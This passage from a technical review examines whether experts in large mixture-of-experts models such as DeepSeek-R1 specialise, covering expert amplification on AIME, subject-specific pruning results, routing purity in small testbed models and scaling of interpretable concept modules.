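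Even that result comes from one layer and one task, with tokens that the researchers picked by hand. The autoencoder also learned 28,672 features from only 200,000 examples, about seven per feature, and the training settings imply about 600 passes through the data. Some of its features may therefore be specific to these transcripts.

Some overlap is also expected because the autoencoder and the router read the same hidden state, so tokens that share a strong feature will often get partly similar router scores. The lists suggest that layer 7's router responds to something like doubt. To show that the experts control reasoning, someone would have to change their output and see whether the reasoning changes.

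### Amplifying two experts

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking*, made this kind of intervention in R1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B. They looked for "cognitive experts", which they identified mainly by how closely an expert's use is tied to the marker that opens the model's written reasoning. For expert $E$ and marker $x$, the score is

$$\text{nPMI}(x, E) = \frac{\log_2 \dfrac{p(E \mid x)}{p(E)}}{-\log_2 p(x, E)}$$

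where $p(E \mid x)$ is how often the router selects the expert at the marker and $p(E)$ is how often it selects the expert overall. The score is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if the expert is always active on the marker and never on anything else.

R1's answers to one set of competition problems averaged 9,219 tokens, with one opening marker each. An expert that is active on every marker and on one token in 32 overall, its share under a balanced load, would score

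$$\frac{\log_2 32}{\log_2 9219} \approx 0.38$$

If it were active on only one token in 1,000, it would score 0.76. Experts that do little besides process the marker therefore score higher on this measure.

Wang and colleagues subtracted each expert's scores for the closing marker and for "Alternatively", a word that R1 often writes when it changes approach. In R1, the top two experts for mathematics were expert 182 in layer 39 and expert 126 in layer 29. Whenever the router selected either one, the researchers multiplied that expert's routing weight by 64. The table shows the number of problems solved, out of 30, in each of two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

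| Model | Problems | Unmodified | Two experts amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | 22 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2025 | 19 | 22 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | AIME 2024 | 26 | 26 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | AIME 2025 | 20 | 22 |

The first row overstates the benefit, because Wang and colleagues used those same problems to choose the number of experts and the multiplier. The 2025 problems are a fairer test, but the gains are only two or three problems. As a control, the researchers amplified two random experts in R1 by various amounts, and the number of 2024 problems solved ranged from 19 to 23. A gain of three is not much bigger than that variation. On the 2025 problems, changing the prompt also raised R1's score to 22, and so did restricting certain words.

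The chosen experts seem to have more influence than random ones. When Wang and colleagues amplified the chosen pair by a factor of 512, R1 solved 14 of the problems from 2024, compared with 19 when they amplified the random pair by the same factor. Very strong amplification made the model repeat meaningless tokens.

Wang and colleagues repeated the search with physics, chemistry and biology questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult questions. Amplifying the experts found with chemistry questions raised the chemistry score from 49.5% to 52.7%. But amplifying the physics experts lowered the physics score from 91.9% to 89.5%, and amplifying the biology experts lowered the biology score from 79.0% to 73.9%. These are changes of only one to three questions (the biology scores fit a set of just 19), so they are weak evidence both that amplification does harm and that each subject has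 its own reasoning experts.

The same two experts ranked highest for mathematics and physics. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that both subjects use a common reasoning strategy. A simpler explanation is that the opening marker is the same token in both subjects, and the router sends it to the same experts. The two experts would then specialize in a formatting token rather than in reasoning. Amplifying them could still affect the whole answer, because later tokens can attend to the marker.

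Wang and colleagues describe the cognitive expert as a hypothetical construct with only empirical support. They could test the simpler explanation by amplifying the experts most closely tied to some other marker that appears once per answer. If that helped as much, the link to reasoning would be doubtful.

### Which experts does each subject need?

Pruning research provides the best evidence that experts in a model of this size specialize by subject. Dong and colleagues ran R1 on mathematics, science and programming problems and ranked each layer's experts by their total routing weight. The top 16 experts in each layer were largely different for the three subjects. In three smaller models, by contrast, another study found a "standing committee" of experts that were used for every exam subject. Model size may partly explain the difference, but so may the method, since the committee study mostly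 looked at the last token of each question, while Dong and colleagues added up the weights over all tokens.

For each subject, they then took the 128 leading experts in every layer, half of that layer's experts, and removed those that were on neither of the other two subjects' lists.

| Experts removed | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 70.9% | 63.3% |
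| Mathematics only | 67.3% | 69.2% | 65.3% |
| Science only | 79.3% | 59.1% | 61.1% |
| Programming only | 78.7% | 71.7% | 55.7% |

Removing each group of experts lowered the score in that group's subject by 8 to 12 points and changed the other scores by little more than two, so the losses can't come from general damage to the model. This test is much better controlled than most removal tests on smaller models. However, the model still did fairly well in the affected subject, so it must also rely on experts that several subjects share. The test also covers only large groups of experts, with labels as broad as "mathematics".

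For the actual pruning, Dong and colleagues used a more detailed score. They took 25 example problems from a subject, let the model answer them, and gave each expert the total

$$I_i = \sum_t g_i(x_t)\,\lVert E_i(x_t) \rVert\,(1 - c_t)$$

where $c_t$ is the cosine similarity between the hidden state before and after the routed experts add their output. The first part is the size of the expert's contribution, as in REAP. The last factor gives more weight to tokens on which the experts change the hidden state a lot. If they barely turn it ($c_t = 0.99$), the token counts for 0.01, and if they turn it further ($c_t = 0.8$), it counts for 0.2. Unlike REAP's average, this score is a sum, so it also favours experts that are active often.

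The choice of experts was surprisingly stable. When Dong and colleagues ranked experts by routing weight, five programming examples identified over 90% of the 128 leading experts, and 25 examples identified 99%. Lists based on four different mathematics competitions overlapped by at least 84%. Two random halves of the experts would overlap by 50% on average, so an overlap of 84% corresponds to a score of 0.68 on Olson and colleagues' scale.

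The next table shows R1's results with 128 or 64 of its 256 experts per layer, chosen separately for each subject. The last column shows the result of keeping a random half.

| Test | All 256 | Best 128 | Best 64 | Random 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 77.1% | 79.2% | 72.8% | 8.3% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 63.3% | 61.1% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Science (GPQA) | 70.9% | 70.1% | 67.5% | 35.0% |
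| Medicine (USMLE) | 92.7% | 91.7% | 26.6% | 57.7% |
| Finance (FinanceIQ) | 82.1% | 78.8% | 33.9% | 0.0% |
| Average of eight tests | 67.2% | 66.6% | 45.2% | 17.4% |

R1 did almost as well with half of its experts as with all of them. With a quarter, it kept most of its ability in mathematics and science but did very badly in medicine and finance.

Two models of the same size can differ greatly in how many experts a subject seems to need, because their developers trained them differently. R1's results therefore don't establish that medical knowledge is spread over more experts than mathematical knowledge. Dong and colleagues also pruned DeepSeek-V3-0324, an updated V3 with the same architecture as R1 but no training in long reasoning. With 64 experts per layer, it scored 84.6% on the medical test, compared with 87.5% when intact. They suspect that pruned reasoning models lose the ability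 to write long answers.

Experts chosen for one subject transferred only partly to others. In this table, R1 keeps 128 experts per layer, and each row shows the subject for which Dong and colleagues chose them. The last column shows results on a test of operating a computer through text commands.

| Experts chosen for | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Medicine | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
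| All experts kept | 77.1% | 63.3% | 70.9% | 92.7% | 40.5% |
| Mathematics | 79.2% | 46.1% | 46.9% | 46.4% | 3.5% |
| Programming | 38.0% | 61.1% | 39.9% | 41.8% | 16.0% |
| Science | 64.6% | 53.6% | 70.1% | 75.9% | 4.2% |

The experts chosen for science preserved much of R1's ability in medicine and mathematics. Of the three sets, the experts chosen for programming worked best for computer use, but R1 still lost more than half of its score. These patterns make sense if related subjects share experts. When Dong and colleagues averaged the expert scores over all the subjects and kept one common set of 128, R1 averaged 61.5% on the eight tests.

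Text on the right subject was not enough to identify the experts R1 needed. When Dong and colleagues chose which experts to keep using mathematical text of the kind found in training data, R1 solved 29.3% of the AIME problems. It solved 79.2% when they used problems together with R1's own solutions, and none when they used general web pages. The difference was much smaller for science, where R1 scored 66.2% with training text and 70.1% with its own answers. At least in mathematics, the retained experts matter for how R1 works through a problem, and "mathematics" is a poor label for them. A researcher who used textbooks to label experts would probably pick out a different group.

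None of this shows that individual experts have clear functions. Keeping 128 experts in each of 58 layers leaves 7,424 experts, and the stricter setting still leaves 3,712. As in smaller models, a subject could depend on many experts that each do several unrelated things.

### Can results from small models be extrapolated?

DeepSeek's (2024) technical report on V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, compares how heavily different kinds of text use each expert in two 16-billion-parameter models. One used a balancing loss and the other used adjustable biases, and the one with biases had more specialised experts. The comparison doesn't show whether V3's own experts are as specialised. Developers often have to extrapolate from smaller models because they can't train a huge model several times to compare designs.

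*MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) examines whether small models can predict which training choices will lead to specialisation in larger ones. The researchers work at Amazon, which also develops closed models, but they trained the study's models from scratch. Most have 270 million parameters and a single MoE layer of 32 experts, with four active per token. The training text is Wikipedia in eight languages with different scripts, such as Thai, Hebrew and Korean, so each language could have four experts to itself.

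This design gives specialisation a clear definition. Falke and colleagues call it routing purity:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_d \frac{f_i^d}{f_i}$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $f_i^d$ is the part of that share from language $d$. An expert whose tokens are 90% Thai contributes 0.9, while an expert with an even mix of the eight languages contributes 0.125. The measure excludes tokens that don't clearly belong to one language, including most digits and punctuation.

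Across 98 training runs, the number of sequences over which training balanced the load mattered most, and the choice of balancing method made little difference. Balancing within a single sequence forced experts to share each language, while balancing over 64 sequences allowed both high purity and an even load. These results agree with those of Qiu and colleagues. Falke and colleagues also found that experts specialised less when the system dropped tokens sent to an overloaded expert.

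They also trained a reference model whose routing they controlled. It predicted text best when they restricted about half of the tokens to the experts for their language and let the router assign the rest. Restricting every token gave the worst result they measured. So even though this text was easy to separate by language, some experts in the best model served more than one language.

To test the findings at a larger scale, Falke and colleagues trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on an ordinary mix of English text, code and mathematics. Balancing over more sequences again improved prediction, especially on scientific papers and mathematics. They didn't measure specialisation in these models but inferred it from the better predictions, and their own small-scale results cast doubt on that inference. Prediction error had a rank correlation of −0.80 with a combined measure of specialisation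 and even expert use on the eight-language data, but only −0.28 for small models trained on the same ordinary mix as the large ones.

Depth also makes it harder to extrapolate to R1. In an eight-layer model with 1.3 billion parameters, purity was low in the first MoE layer under every setting, but it was higher in the last layer than in any of the single-layer models. Results from a single layer are therefore weak evidence of how specialisation varies across R1's 58 MoE layers. R1 is also about 70 times as large as the biggest model in the study.

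Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They work at Guide Labs, a company that builds language models meant to be interpretable from the start. They added a concept module between the main network and the step that predicts the next token, and trained it with labels for more than 33,000 human concepts. They then trained models with computing power spanning three orders of magnitude and measured interpretability in each.

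All four interpretability measures improved with more computing power. Larger models recognised the labelled concepts more accurately and relied on them more for their predictions. Trends from the smaller models closely predicted three of the four measures for the largest model, Steerling-8B. Interpretability therefore doesn't have to decline as a model grows, at least up to Steerling-8B's 8 billion parameters.

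But this result doesn't carry over to experts, because Madsen and colleagues trained the concept module to match labeled concepts, and experts in ordinary MoE models receive no such labels. Researchers can still apply the same method to experts by training a series of models with one recipe and testing whether the trend predicts the next size up.

There is much less evidence behind the expectations for large MoE models. Herbst and colleagues expected their findings to hold in DeepSeek-V3 based only on routing sparsity. The pruning results for R1 are compatible with that expectation, since they show that subjects depend on different groups of experts. But they are equally compatible with each expert handling a dozen unrelated topics, as long as the topics from one subject are concentrated in some experts more than in others. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers could label a few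 hundred of R1's experts from a random sample of the tokens each one receives, and score the labels the same way as for OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b. This would require sparse autoencoders for only a few layers, but they would have to be trained on far more text than the one for layer 7.
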